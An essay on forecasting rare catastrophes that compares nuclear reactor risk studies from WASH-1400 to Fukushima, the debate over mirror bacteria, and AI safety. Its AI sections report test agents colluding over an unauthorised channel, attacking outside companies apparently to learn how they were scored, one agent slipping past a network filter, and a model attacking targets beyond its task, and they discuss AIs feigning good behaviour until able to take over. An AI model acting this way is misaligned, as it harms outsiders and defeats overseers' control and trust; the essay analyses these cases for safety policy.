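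The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975) uses the electricity supply for a reactor's emergency equipment as an example. The equipment needs alternating current to run its pumps and direct current for the controls that switch them on. Losing either disables the equipment, so the probabilities add. If each supply fails once in a thousand times, the probability that the equipment loses power is 0.001 + 0.001, or 0.002.

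Alternating current can come from the public grid or from diesel generators at the plant. The plant loses it only if both fail, so the probability of losing it is the grid's failure probability multiplied by the diesels'. If the grid fails one time in 50 and the diesels one time in 20, the plant loses alternating current one time in a thousand.

An event tree works in the other direction. It starts with an initial failure, such as a broken pipe, and branches according to whether each safety system then works. Suppose a large pipe breaks once in 10,000 reactor-years, and four things matter afterwards:

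- whether the emergency equipment has power
- whether the emergency cooling works
- whether the systems that remove radioactive material from the building's air work
- whether the containment holds.

Four yes-or-no questions give sixteen possible paths. Many of these are impossible, because without power none of the other systems can operate.

A power failure, which has a probability of 0.002 after a pipe break, also disables the emergency cooling and the air-cleaning system, so the probability of losing all three is at least 0.002. Treating the failures as independent would give a much lower figure. If the cooling fails by itself with a probability of 0.005 and the air-cleaning system with a probability of 0.01, multiplying the three probabilities gives one in 10 million. The true probability is at least 20,000 times as high.

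After a large pipe break, the core melts if either the power or the cooling fails, which has a probability of about 0.007. Large pipe breaks would therefore cause one meltdown in about 1.4 million reactor-years. If small leaks are ten times as common and need the same equipment, they would cause ten times as many meltdowns.

A common cause can also disable duplicate equipment. If their failures were independent, two pumps that each fail once in a thousand attempts would fail together once in a million. If one failure in ten comes from something that affects both pumps, such as a mechanic who leaves both valves shut, they will fail together about once in 10,000 attempts, a hundred times as often. A third pump of the same kind would hardly help, because the mechanic could leave its valve shut too.

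### Rasmussen's study

In 1972 the AEC recruited Norman Rasmussen, a professor of nuclear engineering at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, to estimate the risk of reactor accidents with these methods. The AEC's general manager hoped the new study would bury WASH-740, the frightening study of 1957. Commissioner James Ramey feared another embarrassment and said, "If it shows just one human life [lost], I'm against it." Hanauer wanted to go ahead but wondered whether the AEC should dare to attempt the study before it knew how to do one.

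About 60 people worked on the study for three years, and it cost about $4 million. By the time they published it in October 1975, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) had taken over the AEC's regulatory work. The study is usually known by its document number, WASH-1400.

Rasmussen's team analysed two plants in detail, Surry 1 in Virginia and Peach Bottom 2 in Pennsylvania, and applied the results to the 100 reactors they expected the country to have by about 1980. Power reactors had not run long enough to give failure rates for most parts, so the team also used records from other industries, including coal-fired power stations and chemical plants. Many of the rates could have been wrong by a factor of three or ten in either direction, and a few by a factor of 30. A computer combined these uncertainties to give a range for how likely each system was to fail.

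The WASH-1400 team argued that a study of risk could tolerate an error of a factor of ten or more. This is reasonable for comparing the risks of reactors and hurricanes. An error that large matters more to someone who wants to know whether to expect a meltdown soon, because with 100 reactors it is the difference between one meltdown every 200 years and one every 20.

WASH-1400 estimated that a core would melt about once in 20,000 reactor-years. In 1973, before he had done much work with fault trees, Rasmussen had given the AEC a rough estimate of one in a million for a meltdown with serious effects on health. According to Wellock, the new figure ended the influence that "one in a million" had had on regulators.

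The causes were also a surprise. The AEC had written its rules mainly around a sudden break in a large pipe, but Rasmussen's team found that small leaks, transients, human error and common causes contributed more to the risk. Transients are disturbances, such as a loss of outside power, that require the reactor to shut down. General Electric deserves some credit for arguing during the containment debate that the AEC was overlooking small mishaps that could lead to a serious accident.

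WASH-1400 estimated that most meltdowns would kill nobody outside the plant. The worst accident it calculated would kill 3,300 people soon afterwards and do $14 billion of damage, with a probability of about one in a billion per reactor-year. The death toll was almost the same as the 3,400 in WASH-740, and the damage was twice as great. WASH-1400 thus still treated an accident on the scale of the old worst case as possible, but very improbable.

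The summary that most people read was more reassuring than this. Its graphs, which included only deaths soon after an accident, showed that 100 reactors were about as likely to kill 1,000 people as a falling meteorite was. A table in the summary showed that an accident with a probability of one in a million would also cause about 170 cancers a year, most of which would occur over a few decades. Like WASH-740, the graphs also compared calculated risks with risks counted from actual events, such as plane crashes.

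Outside reviewers found mistakes in the 1974 draft. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Analysis of Comments on the Draft WASH-1400 Report* (1975) records about 1,800 pages of comments from about 90 organisations and individuals. The team had used the wrong figure for how quickly radioactive caesium weathers away. Correcting it was the main reason the average number of delayed cancers was about seven times as high in the final version as in the draft.

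A fire at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama led to another correction. In March 1975 a worker there used a candle to check for air leaks and ignited the insulation around the electrical cables. The fire disabled much of one reactor's emergency cooling, and the operators had to use other pumps to keep the core covered with water. Rasmussen's team had considered large electrical fires but had not quantified them in the draft. After the fire they did so, and reported that including them made no significant difference to the total.

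### The Lewis review

Criticism continued after 1975, and in 1977 the NRC appointed a review group under Harold Lewis, a physicist at the University of California, Santa Barbara. In its September 1978 report, the group said that fault trees and event trees were sound and that the NRC should use them more widely. But it could not tell whether Rasmussen's probabilities were too high or too low, and concluded that his team had "greatly understated" the uncertainty. It also found WASH-1400 very hard to follow and thought the summary described its contents poorly.

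Lewis's group also made a less noticed point, that WASH-1400 had identified small leaks, transients and human error as important sources of risk, but the NRC had not given them enough priority in its research or regulation.

In January 1979 the NRC withdrew its endorsement of the summary and said it no longer regarded the estimate of overall risk as reliable. Its judgment of the numbers was fair, but the announcement also gave busy officials a reason to ignore the rest of the study, which was more useful.

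### Three Mile Island

About ten weeks later, at four in the morning on 28 March 1979, the pumps supplying water to the steam generators stopped at Unit 2 of the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania. Backup pumps started, but somebody had left the valves in their pipes shut. The reactor shut down automatically. A relief valve opened to let out the rising pressure and then stuck open.

A light in the control room went out, which the operators took to mean that the relief valve had closed. The light showed only that the valve had received an electrical signal to close. The emergency cooling came on as designed, but the operators had been trained not to let the system overfill, and an instrument showed a high water level, so they turned the cooling down. Water escaped through the open valve for more than two hours, and about half of the core melted.

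Rasmussen's team had identified nearly every step in this sequence. A transient had turned into a small leak, as they had warned it could, and their event trees included a relief valve that fails to close. One maintenance mistake had disabled a set of duplicate pumps. The team had done less well on the operators, mainly considering forgotten steps and slips and paying little attention to the possibility that operators would deliberately turn down working equipment because they misunderstood what was happening.

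There were several reasons why nobody had acted on the analysis:

- Rasmussen's team had studied a Westinghouse plant. Babcock and Wilcox had designed Three Mile Island's reactor, which had less water in its steam generators, so a loss of feedwater was more likely to make the relief valve open.
- The NRC's rules and the operators' training still concentrated on large pipe breaks.
- The people who ran the plant had no obligation to study WASH-1400, and no analysis of their own plant.

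The industry had ignored experience as well as theory. In September 1977 a relief valve had stuck open at Davis-Besse, a similar plant in Ohio, and the operators had also cut back the emergency cooling. That reactor was running at low power, and they found the open valve after about twenty minutes. Bert Dunn, an engineer at Babcock and Wilcox, urged his company to send operators new instructions, but it had not done so by March 1979.

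American power reactors had run for about 500 reactor-years by then. At one meltdown per 20,000 reactor-years, the chance of at least one was about 2.5 percent. If the true rate was ten times as high, the chance was about 22 percent. The accident was therefore about nine times as likely at the higher rate, which is good evidence that Rasmussen's estimate was too low, but not proof. His team had also allowed for an error of a factor of five in their accident probabilities, and at five times their estimated rate the chance was 12 percent.

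The 2.5 percent also depends on when the counting stops. An accident rate calculated right after an accident will be high. American reactors have now run for about 5,000 reactor-years without another meltdown at a power station. Over that whole period, Rasmussen's rate gives a 22 percent chance of at least one meltdown, so the American record is compatible with it.

WASH-1400 was too pessimistic about what would follow a meltdown. Rasmussen's team expected molten fuel to leave the vessel and the containment to fail eventually. At Three Mile Island the fuel stayed in the vessel and the containment held. The public received so little radiation that official estimates of the resulting cancer deaths were about one or none.

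After the accident, the NRC took up Rasmussen's approach, which came to be called probabilistic risk assessment (PRA), and eventually asked every American plant to do its own analysis. This addressed one weakness of the 1975 study, because an analysis of Surry can't show that two safety systems at another plant are connected to the same cable.

### Chernobyl and Fukushima

Chernobyl was hardly a test of WASH-1400. Rasmussen's team studied American water-cooled reactors, while the Soviet reactor used graphite as its moderator, became more reactive when its water boiled, and had no complete containment. Its control rods had graphite sections at their lower ends, so inserting them could briefly raise the power in part of the core. Soviet engineers had measured this effect at another plant, Ignalina, in 1983. On 26 April 1986 the operators at Chernobyl, who did not know that an emergency shutdown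 could raise the power, pressed the shutdown button during a badly run test, and the reactor exploded.

Fukushima was a much better test because its reactors were General Electric boiling-water reactors, much like Peach Bottom 2. On 11 March 2011 an earthquake cut off grid power, and the diesel generators started. Less than an hour later, a tsunami about 14 metres high flooded the site. It disabled all but one of the plant's thirteen diesel generators, either directly or by flooding their switchgear. Three cores melted over the next few days.

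This was a common cause on a very large scale. The plant had plenty of spare generators, but the same wave could reach most of them or the equipment that connected them. Rasmussen's team had considered floods and earthquakes and concluded that they added little to the risk of American plants built to the proper standards. That conclusion depends on designing the plants for a large enough flood. In 2008 the Tokyo Electric Power Company, which owned Fukushima, calculated that a tsunami of more than 15 metres was possible there, but it asked for further study instead of building defences.

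### Counting meltdowns

The world's power reactors had run for roughly 21,000 reactor-years by late 2026. At Rasmussen's rate, about one core should have melted. Five have melted at large power stations: one at Three Mile Island, one at Chernobyl and three at Fukushima. The table gives the chance of at least that many meltdowns if his rate was right and accidents were independent. The reactor-year totals are approximate.

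| What to count | Reactor-years | Expected | Observed | Chance of at least that many |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Melted cores, all reactors | 21,000 | 1.05 | 5 | 0.4% |
| Accidents, all reactors (Fukushima as one) | 21,000 | 1.05 | 3 | 9% |
| Accidents, reactors cooled and moderated by ordinary water | 16,000 | 0.8 | 2 | 19% |
| Accidents, American reactors | 5,000 | 0.25 | 1 | 22% |

The first row is misleading, because the same wave caused all three meltdowns at Fukushima. The other rows suggest that the true rate was probably higher than Rasmussen's, perhaps by a factor of two to four, but they don't rule his estimate out. The record would look worse if it included partial meltdowns at smaller or experimental plants, such as Fermi 1 and the Lucens reactor in Switzerland.

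Defenders of nuclear power object that such counts mix very different reactors. No Western regulator would have licensed Chernobyl, and engineers have improved most plants since 1979. The objection is correct, but it weakens both sides' conclusions. An analyst who excludes every plant that differs in some important way has almost no accidents left to count, and too few reactor-years to confirm that the remaining plants are safe.

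Statisticians have reached different answers for this reason. *How safe is nuclear power?* (Thomas Rose and Trevor Sweeting, 2016) estimated about one core melt per 3,700 reactor-years. *Of Disasters and Dragon Kings* (Spencer Wheatley, Benjamin Sovacool and Didier Sornette, 2016) measured more than 200 accidents and smaller incidents by cost. It found that these events had become less frequent since Chernobyl, but that Chernobyl and Fukushima had cost more than all the others combined. An industry can therefore have fewer accidents without much reducing its expected losses, if most of the losses come from one or two very large accidents.

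### Rare, rarer than predicted, or low in deaths?

People often defend nuclear power's record with three separate claims: accidents have been rare, they have been less frequent than experts predicted, and they have killed few people.

Serious accidents have certainly been rare. Three in 21,000 reactor-years is one in 7,000.

Reactor accidents have been rarer than some predictions and more common than others. The experts consulted for WASH-740 in 1957 estimated the chance of major core damage at between one in 100 and one in 10,000 per reactor-year, and the observed rate is near the optimistic end of that range. But they were too optimistic about major releases of radioactive material. The most pessimistic of them expected one release every 100,000 reactor-years, which would mean 0.2 by now, and there have been two, at Chernobyl and Fukushima. Major accidents have also been more frequent than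 the AEC's informal goal of one in a million reactor-years, and meltdowns have been more frequent than Rasmussen estimated.

The evidence that few people have died is much stronger. The Chernobyl explosion and acute radiation sickness killed about 30 people within a few months, compared with 3,400 in WASH-740's worst case and 45,000 in its unpublished 1965 update. Delayed cancers account for most of the toll. In 2005 a group of United Nations agencies projected up to 4,000 deaths among the most exposed people, and Elisabeth Cardis and colleagues (2006) projected about 16,000 across Europe by 2065. As with Windscale, nobody can identify most of these deaths individually.

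The Japanese government has accepted one Fukushima worker's lung cancer death as related to radiation. Officials attribute more than 2,300 deaths in Fukushima prefecture to the evacuation and its aftermath, many of them among elderly people moved out of hospitals and nursing homes. Some of those who died had fled the tsunami rather than the radiation. Rasmussen's team had modelled evacuation as a way to reduce harm and had not counted deaths from the evacuation.

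Even on high estimates of deaths from its accidents, nuclear power is far safer than fossil fuels. Reactors have produced about 110,000 terawatt-hours of electricity. If Chernobyl eventually kills 16,000 people and all 2,300 deaths in Fukushima count, the toll of the two accidents is about 0.17 deaths per terawatt-hour. With 4,000 deaths for Chernobyl, it is about 0.06. *What are the safest and cleanest sources of energy?*, by Hannah Ritchie of Our World in Data, gives about 25 deaths per terawatt-hour for coal and 3 for gas, mostly from air pollution. Its figures for other sources are 1.3 for hydropower and less than 0.05 each for wind and solar. The 1975 Banqiao dam disaster in China accounts for most of the hydropower figure.

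The early studies, however, underestimated the damage to land and property. Rasmussen's team calculated that the largest accident might force people to leave 290 square miles. The evacuation zones covered about 440 square miles around Fukushima and more than 1,000 around Chernobyl. The team's maximum of $14 billion in damage would be around $85 billion in today's money. The Japanese government expects compensation, decontamination and waste storage after Fukushima to cost about 15 trillion yen, or roughly $100 billion, without counting the work on the wrecked reactors. Three cores melted at Fukushima, while the team's figures were for one, but the team had put the chance of damage on that scale at about one in a billion per reactor-year.

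## Mirror bacteria and advanced AI: assessing what has not been built

People can compare the reactor studies of 1957 and 1975 with the accidents that followed. Nobody can do this yet for mirror bacteria, which don't exist, or for AI systems more capable than today's. Scientists have warned that both could cause a catastrophe, but on different kinds of evidence. They infer the danger of mirror bacteria from well-tested biology, without an organism to study. AI developers can build and test their systems, but they can't predict what the next one will be able to do.

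### Life in reverse

Many biological molecules are chiral, which means they can exist in two forms that mirror each other, like a left and a right glove. All known life builds its proteins from left-handed amino acids and its DNA from right-handed components. In a mirror bacterium, every such molecule would have the opposite form. Evolution can't produce a mirror bacterium from ordinary life, because it works in small steps and would have to reverse all these molecules at once. Scientists might one day make one in a laboratory, though. Chemists already make some mirror molecules, which may be useful as drugs because the body breaks them down slowly.

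In February 2019, some 30 synthetic biologists and ethicists met in Virginia to suggest exciting research for the US National Science Foundation to fund, and mirror bacteria became a favourite. By 2024, many of them feared that such bacteria could threaten all life on Earth. Ornes (2026) traces how they changed their minds in *No one's sure if synthetic mirror life will kill us all*. The 2019 meeting included no immunologists or infectious disease specialists. After another team made the first mirror protein in 1992, chemists at Purdue University briefly pointed out that an escaped mirror organism would be immune to attack by normal life. Synthetic biologists did not take this seriously at the time because nobody was close to making one.

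Kevin Esvelt, a biologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, began to study the danger with funding from Open Philanthropy, a foundation that was collecting research on catastrophic biological risks. In 2022 he described it to David Relman, a microbiologist at Stanford, hoping that Relman would find a mistake. Relman then consulted ecologists and immunologists with the same hope. By early 2024 a growing group was asking experts to refute the hypothesis that mirror cells would threaten humanity's existence.

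*Confronting risks of mirror life* (Adamala, Agashe et al., 2024) set out the group's conclusions in *Science* that December, with a 299-page technical report. Its 38 authors thought that the ability to make a mirror bacterium was at least a decade away. They recommended that nobody make one unless compelling evidence emerges that it would not be extraordinarily dangerous.

Several members of the group had wanted to make mirror bacteria themselves, and Kate Adamala had shared a 2019 grant to explore the technology. Scientists seldom argue for banning their own projects, so their change of mind deserves some weight. But Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, has a stake in the subject because it also helps fund the Mirror Biology Dialogues Fund, a nonprofit that members of the group founded to work on the risk.

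### From molecules to ecosystems

The argument has several steps, and the evidence gets weaker as it goes on:

| Step | Basis |
|---|---|
| Ordinary viruses could not infect a mirror bacterium | Close to certain |
| Immune systems would respond weakly to it | Inferred from experiments on mirror proteins |
| It could find enough food in a body or in the wild | Inferred from what ordinary bacteria can live on |
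| Many predators and natural antibiotics would not control it | Plausible, with less direct evidence |
| It would spread through many ecosystems and kill many species | A scenario that Adamala and colleagues could not rule out |

Viruses called phages kill a large share of the world's bacteria. A phage injects its genes into a cell and relies on the cell's machinery to read them. A mirror cell's machinery could not read ordinary genes, so the infection would fail. Harvard Magazine's *The Dangers of Mirror Life* (2025) quotes Jack Szostak, a Nobel laureate and one of the 38 authors, as "absolutely 100 percent sure" of this. By contrast, he only predicts that mirror bacteria would largely escape the immune system.

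The immune receptors that detect bacteria are chiral, so they may fit the reversed molecules of a mirror bacterium poorly. Timothy Hand, an immunologist at the University of Pittsburgh, was not worried at first because mammals can make antibodies against almost any shape, but the body has to detect an invader before it makes them. In experiments, mirror proteins resisted the enzymes that normally cut up foreign proteins for immune cells to inspect, and they did not reliably lead to antibodies. These experiments used single proteins, however, and a bacterium carries thousands of kinds of molecule.

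If the immune response failed, a mirror bacterium might not need the special mechanisms that most germs use to invade a host. Ordinary bacteria constantly enter the body through small injuries in the skin, gut and lungs, and the immune system clears them. Mirror bacteria would enter the same way and could then multiply. This is why Adamala and colleagues feared infections in an unusually wide range of animals and plants.

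Nearly all the steps depend on the bacterium's molecules being reversed, so it would be a mistake to multiply their probabilities as if they were independent. If immune receptors can't bind to a mirror bacterium, a predator's digestive enzymes probably can't either. Feeding is the exception, because reversal makes it harder for the bacterium. It could use nutrients that have no handedness, but not many of the sugars and amino acids that other microbes eat.

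Adamala and colleagues did not estimate the probability of a disaster. Michael Kay, a co-author, said in a statement quoted by IFLScience that there was not enough information for a definitive estimate. WASH-740 had left a similar gap in 1957, although there were already working reactors to study.

### The critics

Ting Zhu, a molecular biologist at Westlake University in China, makes mirror molecules and thinks mirror organisms are far beyond present science. In *Should research on mirror-image molecular biology be stopped?* (Zhu, 2025), he called for an effort to bridge the differing views. He mainly worries that fear of mirror life will stop useful work on mirror molecules, which can't reproduce.

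Andy Ellington, a biotechnologist at the University of Texas at Austin, doubts the danger. He told Ornes that among possible harms to the human race it was "about position 382 on my list", though he also said that the risk is very difficult to assess because so much is unknown. Mirror bacteria would also have trouble finding food, which makes them less likely to spread. Adamala and colleagues acknowledge this disadvantage but think that freedom from viruses and predators might outweigh it.

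In a stable population of soil bacteria, cells divide about as fast as they die. A simple model assumes that a mirror version would divide more slowly because it finds less food, and die more slowly because fewer things kill it. Its population grows if the death rate falls by a larger fraction than the division rate. For example, if the division rate halves, the population grows if the death rate falls by 60 percent but dies out if it falls by only 40 percent. Nobody knows either fraction for a mirror bacterium, and both would differ from place to place. The bacterium could die out in most environments but establish itself in a few, then evolve.

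Other critics point out that some natural sugars on cells, called glycans, come in both left- and right-handed forms, and that the immune system recognises both. This is a good reason to doubt that a mirror bacterium would be invisible to the immune system, but it doesn't show that the body would respond strongly enough to clear one. According to KZ24's *Опасность зеркальной жизни*, a Russian-language news report, British scientific advisers have also noted that a mirror structure might make it harder for a bacterium to infect ordinary cells. That would matter less for a bacterium that grows in blood or tissue without entering cells.

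Researchers could settle part of this disagreement by exposing animals or cultured tissue to mirror molecules, and both sides support such experiments. The results would tell them much less about how a whole mirror bacterium would fare in soil or the sea. Nuclear engineers could blow up a small reactor in the desert to learn its limits, but bacteria that escaped from an experiment could reproduce and spread.

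### What scientific bodies decided

Several scientific bodies have recommended precautions against mirror life, although none has established that the danger is real. In February 2025 nearly 100 researchers, funders and policymakers signed a statement that nobody should create mirror life unless future research convincingly shows that it would not pose severe risks. Two contributors to the *Science* paper wrote in Think Global Health that, as far as they knew, all research aimed at making mirror bacteria had stopped. UNESCO has since recommended a precautionary global moratorium, and the Alfred P. Sloan Foundation has said it will not fund work leading to a mirror microbe. In March 2026 the UN Secretary-General's Scientific Advisory Board issued a brief on the risks.

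The US National Academies were more guarded. They held a two-day workshop in September 2025 at the request of the Mirror Biology Dialogues Fund, and the proceedings, *Mirror Image Biology* (2026), record disagreement. One participant said that significant evidence for assessing the threat was lacking, and another said it was too early to choose measures to reduce the risk. Open questions included how quickly an immune system would respond, whether natural predators could eat mirror organisms, and whether such organisms might already exist undetected.

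People who agree on the danger still disagree about where research should stop. Adamala would stop short of making mirror ribosomes, the molecular machines that would assemble mirror proteins. Zhu wants to develop them because they could make drugs more efficiently, and he thinks a ribosome is still far from a living cell. Ellington, despite his doubts about the danger, told the workshop that a mirror ribosome might be a red line. Banning only mirror bacteria would sacrifice little, since chemists can make mirror molecules in other ways, but banning mirror ribosomes might mean losing some useful medicines. A ribosome ban therefore needs a stronger justification.

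Adamala and colleagues wanted rules early because they did not trust later safeguards. Laboratories have accidents, and even if one team made a bacterium that could not live outside the laboratory, another could copy the work without that restriction. Hanks, in The Debrief, quotes the technical report's view that releasing mirror viruses to attack the bacteria would have "little realistic prospect" of preventing the harm. The report also warned, according to Noema's *The Doomsday Organism*, that well-intentioned research would probably lead to mirror life if nobody raised serious concerns.

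Governments have few reliable warning signs to wait for, and the first successful experiment might also be the moment when containment becomes impossible, according to Homeland Security News Wire's summary of *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life* (Kalra, Crawford and colleagues, 2026), a RAND Corporation report. The report recommended working openly with rival scientific powers, especially China, because secrecy would fail and make other countries suspicious. In July, *Principles for Communicating the Risks of Mirror Life* (Parker, Crawford and colleagues, 2026) stated that governments had not yet set out policy responses. Specialists met again in Singapore on 28 September.

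### The alarm of 1975

The signatories of February 2025 had met at Asilomar, the California conference centre where geneticists had gathered in 1975 to discuss recombinant DNA, the technique of moving genes from one organism into another. The geneticists feared that an engineered virus or bacterium might escape and cause disease. They agreed to hold back some experiments until there were safety rules, and in June 1976 the National Institutes of Health issued rules that required stricter containment for riskier experiments.

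The feared epidemics never came, either because the precautions worked or because the danger was small to begin with. The second explanation is more likely for most of the work, because the authorities relaxed the rules within a few years and laboratories all over the world then used the technique without such a disaster. The authorities could relax the rules partly because researchers had put the DNA of a mouse virus into gut bacteria and found it far less infectious there than in the virus itself.

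Asilomar therefore shows that expert groups can overestimate a biological danger, and that a false alarm need not do much harm, since genetic engineering still became a large industry. But geneticists in 1975 could run one modest experiment at a time, under containment, and loosen the rules as they learned. Researchers working on mirror bacteria would have no equally modest first step. Asilomar was also less orderly than people remember. Luis Campos, a historian of science at Rice University, told Ornes that the participants did not start on guidelines until lawyers mentioned liability.

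### What can be forecast about AI

A modern AI model consists of billions of numbers. During training, a computer repeatedly adjusts them so that the model gets better at predicting text, and later at completing tasks. Developers choose the data, the size of the model and the training procedure, but they don't write the model's abilities, and nobody can derive those abilities from the procedure. In 1955 McCullough, Mills and Teller could calculate the radioactivity in a reactor core from its power, but AI developers have no formula for predicting whether a planned model will be able to break into a bank's computers.

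Developers can forecast AI models' average performance fairly well. The research group Epoch AI combines many tests into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. In data up to December 2025, the best score was rising by about 15 points a year. OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, scored 150. At that rate, the best score thirteen months later would be about 166, and in September 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 167.

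Some trends are less certain. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, measures the length of tasks that a model can complete half the time, based on how long a skilled person would need. *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) found that this length had doubled every 89 days since 2024. Later estimates by the UK AI Security Institute and Anthropic are nearer four months. Over a year, the length would increase 17-fold at the first rate and eightfold at the second. METR also considers its measurements unreliable above 16 hours, which the best models had reached by spring 2026.

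A smooth average can hide sudden changes in particular abilities. ARC-AGI-3, for example, is a set of unfamiliar interactive puzzles, all of which people can solve. According to the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, the highest score by a leading model was about 0.5 percent in March 2026. Claude Opus 5 reached 30 percent in July, and in September GPT-6 Astra reached 62.7 percent under the foundation's standard conditions. The Epoch index rose at its usual pace, so no one could have inferred the jump from it.

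A modest improvement in reliability can turn a task that an AI model almost always fails into one it usually completes. Suppose a task takes 50 steps and the model must get all of them right. If it succeeds at each step 90 percent of the time, it completes the task about once in 200 attempts. At 99 percent, it completes the task in 61 percent of attempts. To predict when this change will happen, a forecaster would have to know how many steps the task needs and how reliable the next model will be at each of them. Nobody knows the number of steps for a task such as a cyberattack, which a model can approach in many ways.

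AI experts have also tended to underestimate progress. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* (2026) concluded from recent test results that the median expert's forecasts were substantially too low. If the bias is steady, forecasters could predict test scores better by raising their estimates, but they still would not know which dangerous ability will appear first or how a model will use it.

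### GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's policy, the Preparedness Framework, names dangerous abilities in advance and sets two levels for them, High and Critical. In cybersecurity, Critical means roughly that a model could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. The 2025 version called for safeguards even during development for models at this level, but only before release for models at the High level.

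Events in 2026 moved quickly:

- **5 February:** OpenAI treated a model as High in cybersecurity for the first time, as a precaution.
- **7 August:** it said it could not rule out that the unreleased GPT-6 Astra was Critical, and paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter controls.
- **1 September:** it declared that Astra had reached the Critical level.
- **3 September:** it began to release Astra to selected customers, in a version that refuses advanced hacking requests.

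The policy did part of the job of pre-deployment analysis by naming the right kind of danger and defining beforehand what would count as crossing the line. OpenAI also gave only a small group of testers access to Astra's full abilities. But it could find out that Astra had crossed the line only by building and testing it, and even then it took at least 25 days to get from "cannot rule out" to concluding that it had. Enrico Fermi could tell from each day's measurement how close his pile was to going critical, but OpenAI had no comparable curve to predict, before training, that this model would cross the line.

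Some evidence about Astra comes from outside OpenAI, which a sceptic might suspect of exaggerating its own product's power. The UK AI Security Institute tested a pre-release version in a fully simulated environment, with OpenAI's cyber safeguards switched off. *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (The Next Web, September 2026) reports that Astra completed an unrequested attack on targets outside the scope of its task in 29.2 percent of runs, compared with 6.3 percent for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The result concerns behaviour as well as ability, and a list of dangerous skills would not have included it. The institute published it on 28 September, more than three weeks after the release had begun.

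### Harm during a test

By then an unreleased AI system had already done damage. Between 11 and 13 July 2026, AI agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and on 20 July OpenAI found that the attackers were probably its own agents, which it had been testing for hacking skill.

METR's investigation, published in August, found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. They seem to have been trying mainly to find out how the test was scored. Anthropic reported similar incidents to OpenAI's at the end of July, disclosing that its models had broken into three real organisations during badly configured tests, some of them as early as April.

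Researchers had warned for years, in general terms, that AI systems look for high scores in ways their designers did not intend. These warnings gave OpenAI a reason to expect some cheating, but they did not prevent hundreds of its agents from attacking another company. OpenAI did not recognise the agents as its own until a week after the attack ended.

A reactor is relatively safe before deployment, because it can't harm anyone without fuel, and the engineers who destroyed BORAX-I stood half a mile away. An AI agent can endanger outsiders during training or testing if it finds a way onto the internet. On 20 September, according to the Press Trust of India, an agent in one of OpenAI's training runs got past a network filter and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped the run and said it would pause other training and testing that involved tool use by its most capable models. Even a thorough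 analysis of a model before release may therefore come too late to prevent harm.

### Safety cases before training continues

In September 2026 OpenAI proposed that developers be required to present a safety case before continuing a large training run. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The proposal would move the decisive check from a model's release to its training, which makes sense after July.

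It is hard to say what the evidence would be. A developer could argue that the model is too weak to do serious harm. Tests can support this for the current model, but continuing the run is meant to make it stronger. The developer could argue instead that the model is capable but would not want to cause harm, which is hard to show while nobody can reliably read a model's aims from its parameters. Or the developer could argue that the model can't escape, whatever it wants. Like the exclusion distance around early reactors, this argument depends less on knowing how an accident would start. It is probably the most promising of the three, but OpenAI had also believed in July that its agents were isolated.

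Stopping partway through training lets testers examine the half-trained model instead of reasoning about one that doesn't exist. But the company will have spent a great deal by then, as the builders of Fermi 1 had when they applied to operate it. The proposal would work better if regulators set the passing standard before training began and someone other than the developer judged the results.

A safety case can also become mere paperwork. Sofia Guerra and Heidy Khlaaf, two safety engineers, wrote a report for the AI Now Institute on companies that want to use AI to write licensing documents for nuclear plants. They argue that the purpose of licensing is to reason about a plant's safety, understand it, and explain to others why the plant is safe. A document that nobody had to think through would defeat that purpose. The same would be true of a safety case for an AI model, especially if the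 developer had another model write it.

### Is nuclear power the right comparison?

In *The Tale of Chicago Pile-1*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that AI developers are badly prepared because nobody can model AI even a fraction as well as Fermi understood chain reactions. They imagine people stacking Fermi's bricks without knowing the physics. One character asks why anyone should worry when scientists can't agree on where the dangerous threshold lies. The other replies that the disagreement is a reason to worry more, since it shows that nobody knows what they are doing.

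The reply is convincing if there is good reason to think that a threshold exists. In the story, people had such a reason because the bricks warmed up faster as they brought them together. The dispute is over whether AI has a comparable threshold, beyond which people lose control permanently, and ignorance alone doesn't show that it does.

In *A Closer Look at Before and After*, an essay that accompanies their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that researchers can safely test an AI only while it is too weak to overpower them, but need to know how it will behave once it is strong enough. They compare this to testing whether a colleague would abuse power over a country by making him the pretend dictator of a town, where he knows that the townspeople can still throw him out. Researchers could try to fool an AI into thinking that it had a real chance to take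 over, but an AI that falls for this is less capable than one that would not. Any conclusion about the stronger system therefore depends on an untested theory of how minds change as they grow.

This is the most serious objection to relying on tests. It is less decisive if AI improves in small steps, because each model then differs little from one already observed, and early misbehaviour gives some warning. The agents of July 2026 were too weak to threaten humanity, but their developers still learned something important from them. Yudkowsky and Soares would answer that a small step in ability can still be the first to offer a real chance of success. The ARC-AGI-3 results give them some support, since one ability changed by a very large amount within six months while overall progress was steady.

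In *How AI Can Be Regulated Like Nuclear Energy* (2023), Heidy Khlaaf draws nearly the opposite lesson from nuclear history. She argues that the risk of nuclear catastrophe rests on known science, which physicists studied carefully even during the Manhattan Project, while there is no scientific basis for saying how or when an artificial general intelligence would emerge, if it ever does. She accuses AI companies of warning of extinction to win exclusive licences and to draw attention away from the harm their products already do. She notes that Sam Altman, OpenAI's head, called for licences for powerful future models while objecting to European rules for existing ones.

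Her alternative comes from safety engineering, where small failures matter because they can combine into large ones. Nuclear regulators examine everything down to the concrete. If developers can't prevent present harms, such as discrimination or cheaper cyberattacks, she sees no reason to trust them to prevent larger ones. She therefore wants nuclear assurance methods applied to high-risk uses of AI, but not a general licence for AI.

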